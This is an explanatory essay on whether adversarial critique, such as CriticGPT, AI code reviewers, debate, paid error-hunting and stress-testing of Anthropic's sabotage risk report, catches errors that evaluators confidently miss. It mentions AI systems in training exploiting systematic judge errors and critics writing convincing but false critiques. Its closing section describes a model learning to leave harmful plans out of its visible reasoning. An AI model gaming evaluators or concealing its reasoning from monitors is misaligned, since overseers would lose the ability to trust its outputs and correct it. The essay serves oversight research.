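# Whether adversarial critique can surface errors an evaluator is confident about

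## What is a confident error, and why do ordinary checks miss it?

Adversarial critique means assigning a person or an AI model to find fault with an answer, or with a judgment someone has already made about that answer. AI researchers study it because developers train their systems on such judgments, and some of those judgments are wrong. The evaluator is the person or model whose judgment becomes the training label. Evaluators often doubt the judgments they get wrong, and developers can act on that doubt with little effort. A confident error is a wrong judgment that the evaluator holds with high confidence, so checks that rely on the evaluator's doubt miss it.

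### How judgments train a model

The best-known method of training on judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people rate different responses to the same request against each other, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes for ChatGPT. Developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer and score them accordingly. Finally, the AI produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

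The evaluator can be a human or a learned model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three kinds of learned evaluator now in use: reward models fitted to preferences, process reward models that score the steps of a solution, and LLM judges (large language models prompted to grade answers).

When an evaluator wrongly labels a bad answer as good, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the AI learns to give more of them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, say RLHF is fundamentally limited by people's capacity to evaluate output, and warn that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in evaluation could produce dangerous behaviour. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many labels, but the reward model learns the mistakes that evaluators make consistently. One such mistake may be preferring a fluent wrong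 answer to a clumsy right one, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common errors in preference data.

Wrong labels also turn up in published data. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of about 8,500 usable pairs from the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. The number of errors confirmed depended on how they were arbitrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 wrong labels, at least two of three arbitrating models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

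### Being wrong and being unsure

An evaluator's accuracy is how often it is right, and its confidence is how likely it thinks a given judgment is to be right. An evaluator is calibrated when the two match, so that nine in ten of the judgments it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator makes confident errors, because one in ten of those judgments is wrong and seems to the evaluator just like the other nine.

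Programmers can be confident that their code is secure when it isn't. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Those with an early AI assistant, OpenAI's Codex, wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers with and without GitHub Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o. Although the researchers told participants in advance that they would assess security, many still did not recognise that their finished code was insecure.

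AI judges make confident errors too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked a range of models to pick the better of two answers and attach a probability to the verdict, using two public benchmarks, RewardBench and the harder JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. GPT-6 Astra gave a probability of 0.9 or more to 41% of its wrong verdicts on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% and 68%. These models ran at low reasoning effort, so the figures may not hold for slower, more expensive judging. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider still when three judges had to decide, without any reference text, whether general responses contained false claims. Their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96, but they agreed with the human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

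### A worked example

One task set by Perry and colleagues was to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". OpenAI later used the same task to illustrate CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT's solution converts the requested path to its absolute, normalized form and opens the file if the result starts with the characters "/safedir".

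| Requested path | Starts with "/safedir" once tidied? | What the code does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | yes | opens the file | open it |
| /etc/passwd | no | refuses | refuse |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | no (it becomes /etc/passwd) | refuses | refuse |
| /safedir_other/pay.txt | yes | opens the file | refuse |

The last row shows the flaw. "/safedir_other" is a different folder, but its name begins with the same eight characters, and the test compares characters when it should compare whole folder names.

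Suppose a rater has to mark this code as correct or incorrect. She sees that it contains a check. She tries a file inside the folder and a file outside it, and the code handles both correctly. If she knows some security, she also tries the third path, which uses two dots to mean "go up one level", a well-known way to escape from a folder. The code handles that correctly too. She marks it correct and is sure of it, with good reason, because it passed every test she thought of, but she didn't think of the one that would have revealed the error.

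CriticGPT's comment on the solution quotes the line with the test and says it is insecure because a user could exploit it through similarly named directories or through symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to a file in another. It recommends a function that compares paths folder by folder, which fixes the naming problem but not the one with links, because the tidying step leaves them in place.

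### Checks that wait for doubt

Three common safeguards would have missed the rater's mistake. The simplest is to let evaluators abstain. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors reviewing code declined 4% of tasks, mostly because the text was not in English or the task was broken. The rater in the example would have had no reason to decline.

Asking for help also depends on doubt, because a person has to suspect a problem before asking about it. Only two of the 44 developers whom Mousavi and colleagues observed explicitly considered security in their requests to Copilot. Looking things up doesn't reliably create doubt either. In one experiment from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

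The third safeguard is escalation, which means accepting confident judgments and sending doubtful ones to a better evaluator. This works to a limited extent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI rater check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences. They ran the rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict. People rated the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict stood for the rest. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

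The same figures imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, and that more than half of them, about 125, were in the 1,638 sentences that no person checked, though the AI had only moderate confidence in some of these. Sending more sentences to people would not have solved the problem. Once the confidence threshold rose to roughly 0.74, the combination of people and AI lost its advantage over the AI alone, because people were less accurate than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was higher.

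Li and colleagues found that errors escaped escalation less often in a similar scheme. Their first-stage judge was JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns label probabilities and no text. Of the verdicts it gave with at least 0.9 confidence, 20 of 1,130 were wrong on RewardBench and 7 of 123 on JudgeBench. On a third benchmark, which varies the style of the answers, the error rate among confident verdicts was 1.5% when the better answer was written more elaborately and 7.9% when the worse answer was. Errors therefore escaped escalation most often when something in the answer misled the judge, and an AI in training could learn to exploit those errors.

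### Agreement between evaluators

Developers can also collect several judgments of each answer and treat disagreement as a warning. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that some early RLHF projects chose their raters partly by how well they agreed, while others deliberately did not. Comparing judgments can expose an error even when the evaluator who made it has no doubts, but only if other evaluators don't make the same mistake. A second rater who reads the "/safedir" code may well try the same three paths and reach the same verdict.

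Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the problem. If $n$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$ (zero when their errors are unrelated, one when they always err together), then their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten small open-weight judges, built from five models with two prompts each, had a correlation of about 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. More accurate judges did not have more independent errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

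A unanimous panel can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the set, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Escalation has the same problem when the second evaluator resembles the first. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) checked three LLM judges' verdicts on 84 of JEV's most confident errors. The judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of these errors are debatable, because human raters disagreed on most of the items that had several raters.

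### Critique, debate and consultancy

The rater of the "/safedir" code lacks the fourth path in the table, and somebody else has to supply it. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

A critique is a statement of what is wrong with an answer or judgment, ideally pointing to a place the evaluator can check. The critic is the person or model that writes it. CriticGPT, for instance, takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer.

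In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before an evaluator, called the judge, and each has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's case. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) assigns the consultant's answer and runs every question once for each answer, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adds an open version in which the consultant picks its own side, which is closer to how people normally use an AI system. Comparing debate with consultancy shows how much the opponent contributes.

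Debate experiments are less direct evidence about confident errors than they seem. McAleese and colleagues point out that the early ones relied mainly on questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Those judges started out not knowing the answer, whereas the "/safedir" rater starts out with a firm and wrong view that the critic has to overturn.

### From critique to correction

A critique corrects a confident error only if the critic notices the flaw, the evaluator can check the claim, and the evaluator then revises the judgment. In the example, the critic would have missed the flaw if it had tried only the first three paths. The check is easy, since the rater can create a folder called "/safedir_other", run the function and watch it open a forbidden file. She could still refuse to revise, perhaps because she thinks nobody would give a folder that name.

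A critic's catch rate is the share of wrong judgments for which it identifies a real flaw, and its false alarm rate is the share of right judgments for which it reports a flaw that isn't there. A critic that objects to everything may have an excellent catch rate and still be useless. The evaluator's correction rate is the share of wrong judgments that the evaluator corrects after a valid critique, and the spoiling rate is the share of right judgments that the evaluator abandons after an invalid one. An evaluator who gives in to every objection will have a high spoiling rate as well as a high correction rate. This is a practical risk, since OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about nonexistent bugs that CriticGPT had reported.

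### How studies measure confidence

Some studies measure confidence by asking for it directly. Recchia and colleagues had participants state a probability for their answer before and after they talked to an AI system, which shows changes in confidence as well as changes in verdict. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt asking an AI judge for its choice and a confidence score from 0 to 100. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) defines a "High-Confidence Error Rate" as the share of all cases in which a system is wrong while rating its own confidence at 9 or more out of 10. On questions of statutory law, the rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT. These percentages are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who divided by the number of errors rather than the number of cases.

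Most studies of critics record only that an evaluator passed the work as correct, not how confident the evaluator was. McAleese and colleagues, for example, went back to answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". That rating is only a proxy for confidence, since the annotator may have been certain, in a hurry, or mildly uneasy with no place on the form to say so. A critic that finds a real flaw in such an answer has found something the evaluator missed, but the rating alone can't show whether the critic could have changed the mind of an evaluator who was sure.

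## Do AI critics find errors in work already passed as correct?

AI critics have found errors in work that people had already accepted, including ChatGPT's training data and a set of mathematics problems that specialists had peer-reviewed. The share of errors they find is much harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of the errors in accepted work and so nobody can count the ones a critic missed. When OpenAI trained CriticGPT in 2024, it avoided this problem by paying people to insert errors into the work the model reviewed.

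### Planted bugs

CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, so it is now several generations old. McAleese and colleagues trained it with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, but with people rating critiques of code instead of answers to users.

The researchers started with real requests from ChatGPT's training pipeline, choosing those where at least half of the model's answer was Python code. A contractor added a subtle bug to each answer, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

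The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or fake problems, and how good it was overall. CriticGPT's reward model was trained on the overall rankings.

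Planted bugs make critiques easier to rate. When comparing critiques of ordinary, unedited code, a contractor may well prefer a clear, well-written critique that mentions nothing important to one that makes an obscure claim about a Python library, which the contractor can't verify. If both critiques miss the real bug, the contractor may miss it too. People who struggle to judge code also struggle to judge critiques of it, and a critic trained on their ratings could learn to write convincing critiques that are wrong. When a bug has been planted, the contractor already knows about it and only has to check whether each critique mentions it.

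Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique included the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people did the rating in that comparison.

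One drawback of the method is that contractors plant only the kinds of bug they think of. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This matters especially for errors an evaluator is confident about, because reviewers who never think to look for an error probably never think to plant it either.

### Comparison with paid reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of buggy code. One contained planted bugs held out of training, and the other contained natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that an original rater had marked down with a clear explanation. The natural bugs were less severe and easier to find. Only the planted bugs can be used to test whether a critic notices what people miss, because a new reviewer sees that code without knowing what is wrong with it, whereas a person had already noticed every natural bug.

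The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and they could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. On planted bugs, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time.

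The researchers attributed the gap mostly to the length of the reviews, since people made fewer comments. Reviewers also lacked knowledge of particular libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers were certain that some programmers could beat the models. But the contractors are the right comparison for training data, because ChatGPT was trained on ratings from people like them. If they miss a bug in a 50-minute review, they would probably pass the same code in an ordinary rating task.

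None of these reviewers stated how confident they were. The study's only evidence about errors where the evaluator's confidence is known is in an appendix, and the evaluator there was a model. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate the probability that a piece of code was good, then selected the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics caught the planted bug in about 54% of them.

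This is a real catch rate on confident errors, and it is encouraging because it suggests that one AI system can catch errors that another confidently misses, even when the same company built both. The result is narrow, though, because people had made the bugs, nobody measured how often the critics raised false alarms about code the classifier had confidently and correctly accepted, and the classifier could not read a critique and change its verdict. The researchers were investigating a different question, raised by the 2022 self-critique study by Saunders and colleagues, of whether a model can tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. They often found the reverse, with the critic describing a bug that the classifier had failed to detect.

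### Catching more bugs and inventing more

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. CriticGPT's full critique of the "/safedir" code identifies the flawed folder check, but also objects that users can't write to the files the code opens, which the task didn't require. It also warns that printed error messages could expose sensitive details. OpenAI concedes that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues. In another published sample, about a function that encrypts text, at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes a bug that doesn't exist.

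McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It forces CriticGPT to begin a comment by quoting a passage of the code, and samples four ways of continuing. The reward model scores them, the procedure keeps the best two, and CriticGPT then has to add another comment to each. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

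$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose a critique with two passages has a score of 1.0 and one with five passages has a score of 0.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A higher setting therefore catches more bugs and lets through more invented ones.

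The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels, because collecting a separate round of training data at each setting was too expensive. They found that people could improve the trade-off. When contractors started from a critique CriticGPT had written, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people did alone and reported fewer fake problems than CriticGPT did alone. Their critiques still contained more nitpicks and invented bugs than those people wrote without help.

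In one experiment in the study, the researchers took difficult programming-contest problems and paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running either, and the critiques gave them no significant help. The critic couldn't spot the bugs. It got one attempt at each solution, whereas the researchers had needed to sample many solutions from ChatGPT before it solved problems this hard. They used an early critic without the search procedure, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger one could do. But it does show that a critic can do well on planted bugs and still fail on harder problems, where human judges also need the most help.

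### The "flawless" answers

In the study's most direct test of work that people had passed as correct, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large subset of ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code, so they were outside what the critic had trained on. When the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Other contractors rated "flawless" answers without seeing a critique, and gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

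The 24% and the 6% are shares of different groups of answers, so they don't show that CriticGPT finds four times as many errors as a second person. The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% is a share of the "flawless" answers that a second contractor rated, whether or not CriticGPT would have flagged them. The researchers don't report how many answers CriticGPT flagged, and the comparison depends heavily on that number. The table shows how the comparison changes with that number for 1,000 "flawless" answers.

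| Answers CriticGPT flags, out of 1,000 | Marked down by contractors who review the flagged answers with critiques | Marked down by second contractors who rate all 1,000 without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 60 |
| 250 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 | 120 | 60 |

When people reviewed answers that CriticGPT had selected and critiqued, 24% lost their good rating, compared with 6% of answers reviewed without its help. If CriticGPT flagged fewer than a quarter of the answers, then a second human rating of everything would have marked down more of them, but with much more work. Developers who can recheck only part of their data would benefit from CriticGPT's higher rate. They could gain more by starting with the critiques that the reward model scored highest, which were more likely to have caught a real problem and less likely to contain an invented one.

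Even the fourfold difference has more than one possible cause. CriticGPT may have flagged worse answers, which a second contractor would have marked down anyway. Its critiques may have pointed to flaws that the contractor would otherwise have missed. Or they may have led some contractors to mark down good answers, in which case part of the 24% would be new errors rather than corrections. Researchers could separate these effects by randomly showing or hiding the critique for each flagged answer and having an expert settle the disagreements.

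The remaining 76% of flags were not all false alarms either, since a critique can point out a real flaw that is too small to change the rating much. The test therefore doesn't give a false alarm rate. It doesn't give a catch rate either, because that would have required searching for errors in the answers CriticGPT didn't flag. The study did show that a critic trained mainly on planted bugs in code could help people find hundreds of problems in answers that an annotator had called flawless.

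### FrontierMath

The ChatGPT annotators were contractors with a long queue of tasks, whereas the original evaluators for FrontierMath were experts with much more reason to be careful. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A program marks a model's answer to each problem by comparing it with a stored answer. If the stored answer is wrong, or doesn't match the problem as written, the program marks correct work as incorrect.

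*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Other expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors needing correction in about 1 in 20 problems.

Epoch AI corrected more errors in January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It fixed one problem in the hardest tier, the program that graded another, and the wording of a problem it had published as a sample. Several models had been giving the right answer to the sample problem as it was originally worded.

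On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a broader, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. The new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

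| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 42% is the share of problems that Epoch corrected or removed, not the share that the AI flagged. The flags Epoch announced in May covered about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117. Epoch changed 147, so at least 30 or so of the changed problems were not among those flags. The AI may have flagged them later, or human reviewers may have found them. Some may also have had errors too minor to count as "fatal" in the May announcement. Epoch doesn't say in its notices which errors the AI found and which the reviewers found, which model it used, or how many flags turned out to be wrong.

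They do allow a rough estimate. If all 117 flags were valid, the AI had found about 80% of the 147 flawed problems by May, with no false alarms. If only just over half were valid, the least that "most" can mean, it had found about 40% and had wrongly flagged nearly 60 of the 203 problems that Epoch left alone. The difference matters to whoever checks the flags, because a single problem at this level can take a specialist hours. Any undiscovered errors would lower the catch rate in both cases.

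Even in the pessimistic case, the share is just over half of a third, or about 17% of the benchmark, which is more than three times the share in which the second reviewers had found errors in the earlier human review. If around 42% of problems were already flawed in 2024, those reviewers caught only about one flawed problem in eight. This comparison is loose, because Epoch added many problems after 2024, including all of Tier 4, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors.

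Much of the difference is probably due to models getting better at solving the problems themselves. When Besiroglu and colleagues announced the benchmark, no model they tested could solve more than 2% of it. By June 2026 the leading model scored close to 90%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on Epoch's newsletter and a secondary leaderboard. A model that can solve a problem can compare its own answer with the stored one and investigate when they differ. Otherwise it has to find the mistake by reading someone else's work, as CriticGPT had to with the contest problems.

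The errors had also distorted the benchmark's scores. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the corrections and 72.5% after them, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in that tier and removed 7, so the corrections could explain the whole rise only if the model had been right on nearly all of the corrected problems. Differences between the two test runs may explain some of it. But if the corrections explain even half of the rise, many of the model's answers that the benchmark had marked wrong were right.

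Epoch has not published how confident the problem writers and peer reviewers were about individual problems. The nearest substitute is the estimate of 1 error in 20, which implies that each stored answer had about a 95% chance of being correct. Later corrections suggest a figure closer to 58%. That is serious overconfidence about the benchmark as a whole, although some writers may have had unrecorded doubts about their own problems.

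### AI reviewers in everyday use

Software companies now run AI critics on large amounts of code. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained this reviewer as part of its Codex coding models. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

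CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer. The newer reviewer can read all the project's files and run code. When the researchers gave these abilities to GPT-5, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 still identified many important problems but made many incorrect comments. Whether a change is correct can depend on other files, and a reviewer that can run the code can test a suspicion before reporting it.

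OpenAI deliberately accepted a lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as a sum of costs and benefits. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves if so, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. The expected value of making the comment is

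$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

This is positive, and the comment therefore worth making, when

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm does harm equal to 10 minutes' work. If the bug would take an hour to deal with later, the reviewer should make the comment whenever it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 20 minutes, the comment needs more than a 50% chance. A reviewer that follows this rule will deliberately leave some real bugs unreported. The researchers make the opposite choice for the automated checks they use while training code-writing models, preferring false alarms to missed errors.

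Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive.

These acceptance figures are only a rough guide to how often the reviewer is right. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or act on an incorrect one because making the change is quicker than arguing. The reactions also come only from people who chose to leave one. The 52.7% is not comparable with the 24% for "flawless" answers, because even renaming a variable counts as accepting a comment, while the ChatGPT contractors had to find a problem that substantially lowered a rating.

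The reviewer's catch rate is known only for bugs that someone had already found. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, and varied how much computation it could use. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the severe issues. Extra computation mainly reduced false alarms. With less computation, performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the writer and reviewer may overlook some of the same errors. The test would not include any such errors that the earlier reviewer missed.

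OpenHands, a smaller company than OpenAI that makes coding agents, has the same gap in how it measures its reviewer. *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes how the company uses a language model to list every suggestion on a pull request, whether from its review bot or from a person, and record which ones made it into the final code. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopted, and recall is also calculated from adopted suggestions. Neither figure includes problems that both the bot and the people missed because they were wrongly satisfied with the code.

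These reviewers also see the work at a different stage from the critics in the other two cases. OpenHands reports that its bot is almost always the first to review a change. The code's author presumably thinks it is ready, but no other person has approved it yet, and nobody asks the author how confident they are. To learn whether the bot catches errors that human reviewers would accept, a company could withhold the bot's comments on some changes until a person had approved the changes, and then count the real problems the comments identified.

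Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI have seen fewer accepted code changes that later needed a bug fix, which is some evidence that their AI reviewer catches errors people would have let through. They don't say how many fewer, or what else changed over the same period. They also warn that teams may come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. If that happens, developers will be more confident in code whose bugs the reviewer missed, and will have less reason to look for those bugs.

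## Do people assigned to attack a judgment find what its makers missed?

People assigned to attack a judgment have found errors its makers missed, both in published research and in an AI company's assessment of its own model. The second contractors who marked down 6% of ChatGPT's "flawless" answers had a different task, since OpenAI asked them to rate the answers rather than look for faults. Researchers have studied deliberate opposition for decades, mostly in small groups deciding on business strategy or legal compensation. In some of these experiments, people responded differently to the same objection depending on why the critic raised it.

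### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate argues against a plan or opinion because they were asked to, whatever they believe. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans. Researchers usually compare these techniques with an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation from staff experts that nobody argues against.

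Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research as showing that groups do better with devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than with the expert approach. But *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, which compares all three approaches in an experiment, notes that previous results conflicted. Participants read about a company and proposed strategies for it, after receiving one of the three treatments in writing or on video.

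These experiments are only indirect evidence about confident errors. The participants were new to the company, so they probably had no firm judgment for the devil's advocate to attack. A business case also has no answer key, so researchers could assess the quality of a recommendation but couldn't count the mistakes a critic exposed.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes her experiment with people who had already taken a position. Each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others agreed with her that compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter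 had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter made the same arguments in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts, separating the participants' own ideas from repetitions of what others had said.

Participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, while those who faced a sincere dissenter thought about the case in more varied ways.

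One possible reason is that nobody knew what the devil's advocate thought. Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in a later experiment by telling some participants the advocate's real opinion, which either matched the assigned position or didn't. They also counted and rated the solutions participants proposed. The sincere dissenter still did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including the one known to believe the position. So assigning someone to make an objection seems to weaken it, even when people know the critic believes it.

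In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but that they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate can't be persuaded, because the role requires them to keep objecting, so the group may treat the objection as a formality. Nemeth also says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even when the challenger is wrong. That may help a group that needs more ideas, but when the aim is a correct label, a wrong objection can also lead people to abandon a correct judgment.

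These experiments tested how an audience responds to assigned and sincere critics. They can't show whether assigned critics find fewer flaws than sincere ones, because the researchers wrote the arguments themselves. CriticGPT and the two sides in an AI debate are also assigned critics, and evaluators may discount their objections in the same way, although nobody in Nemeth's experiments was responding to an AI system.

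### Paying people to find errors

A critic's motives matter less when others can check the objection. The psychologist Malte Elson leads a group of researchers applying this idea to science through ERROR, a programme that pays people to find mistakes in published papers. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues argue that peer review is not designed to catch errors, that most errors are found by chance, and that scientists rarely have an incentive to look for them.

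One of ERROR's founders, Ruben Arslan, had already tried asking for corrections without paying. He put an anonymous form online for reporting mistakes in his work. Arslan recalls in *Bug Bounty Program* that the form brought in only one report, though it was a good one that led to a published correction. He got more corrections by "stepping on people's toes" with his research, because those people had a reason to look for mistakes. He then began offering money, borrowing the idea from software companies that pay outsiders to report bugs.

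ERROR started in February 2024 and focuses on highly cited papers. According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for finding errors, with the largest bonuses for errors serious enough to cause a major correction or a retraction. Authors who submit a paper receive 250 francs, according to Horizons (2024). The programme began with 250,000 francs. Leaving aside running costs, that would cover reviewer and author payments for about 200 reviews at the full base rate if none found an error, or about 67 if every one earned the maximum bonus.

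In January 2025, ERROR (2025) reported a major error in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues, which had linked disproportionate use of lethal force by police to racial bias in the surrounding region. The reviewer, Will Lowe, had read the paper and tried to reproduce its analysis. The error affected one of the core conclusions, and ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction.

ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree, partly because it needs their data and code. Authors with private doubts may well refuse, so the programme can't estimate how common errors are across science. But requiring consent makes its findings more relevant to confident errors, since authors who volunteer for a hostile check probably expect their paper to pass. The Hehman paper shows that such a check can find errors, but not how many it misses.

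### Anthropic's pilot risk report

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave two teams of critics a judgment that was much harder to check. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4, then several months old, posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes of its own accord that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) said it was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment, although its staff could not agree on a numerical probability.

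Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) revised the assessment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* several times with help from Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025), the report's lead author, says the internal team had all the information the report's writers had and set out to check every fact and write a critique. METR saw the full text, including passages Anthropic withheld from the public, and could request information from many parts of the company.

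The most important error was about how Anthropic had trained the model. Claude Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic looked for harmful intentions partly by reading this text. But if training penalises a model for writing about harmful plans, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without giving them up. Innocent-looking reasoning would then be much weaker evidence that the model had no harmful plans.

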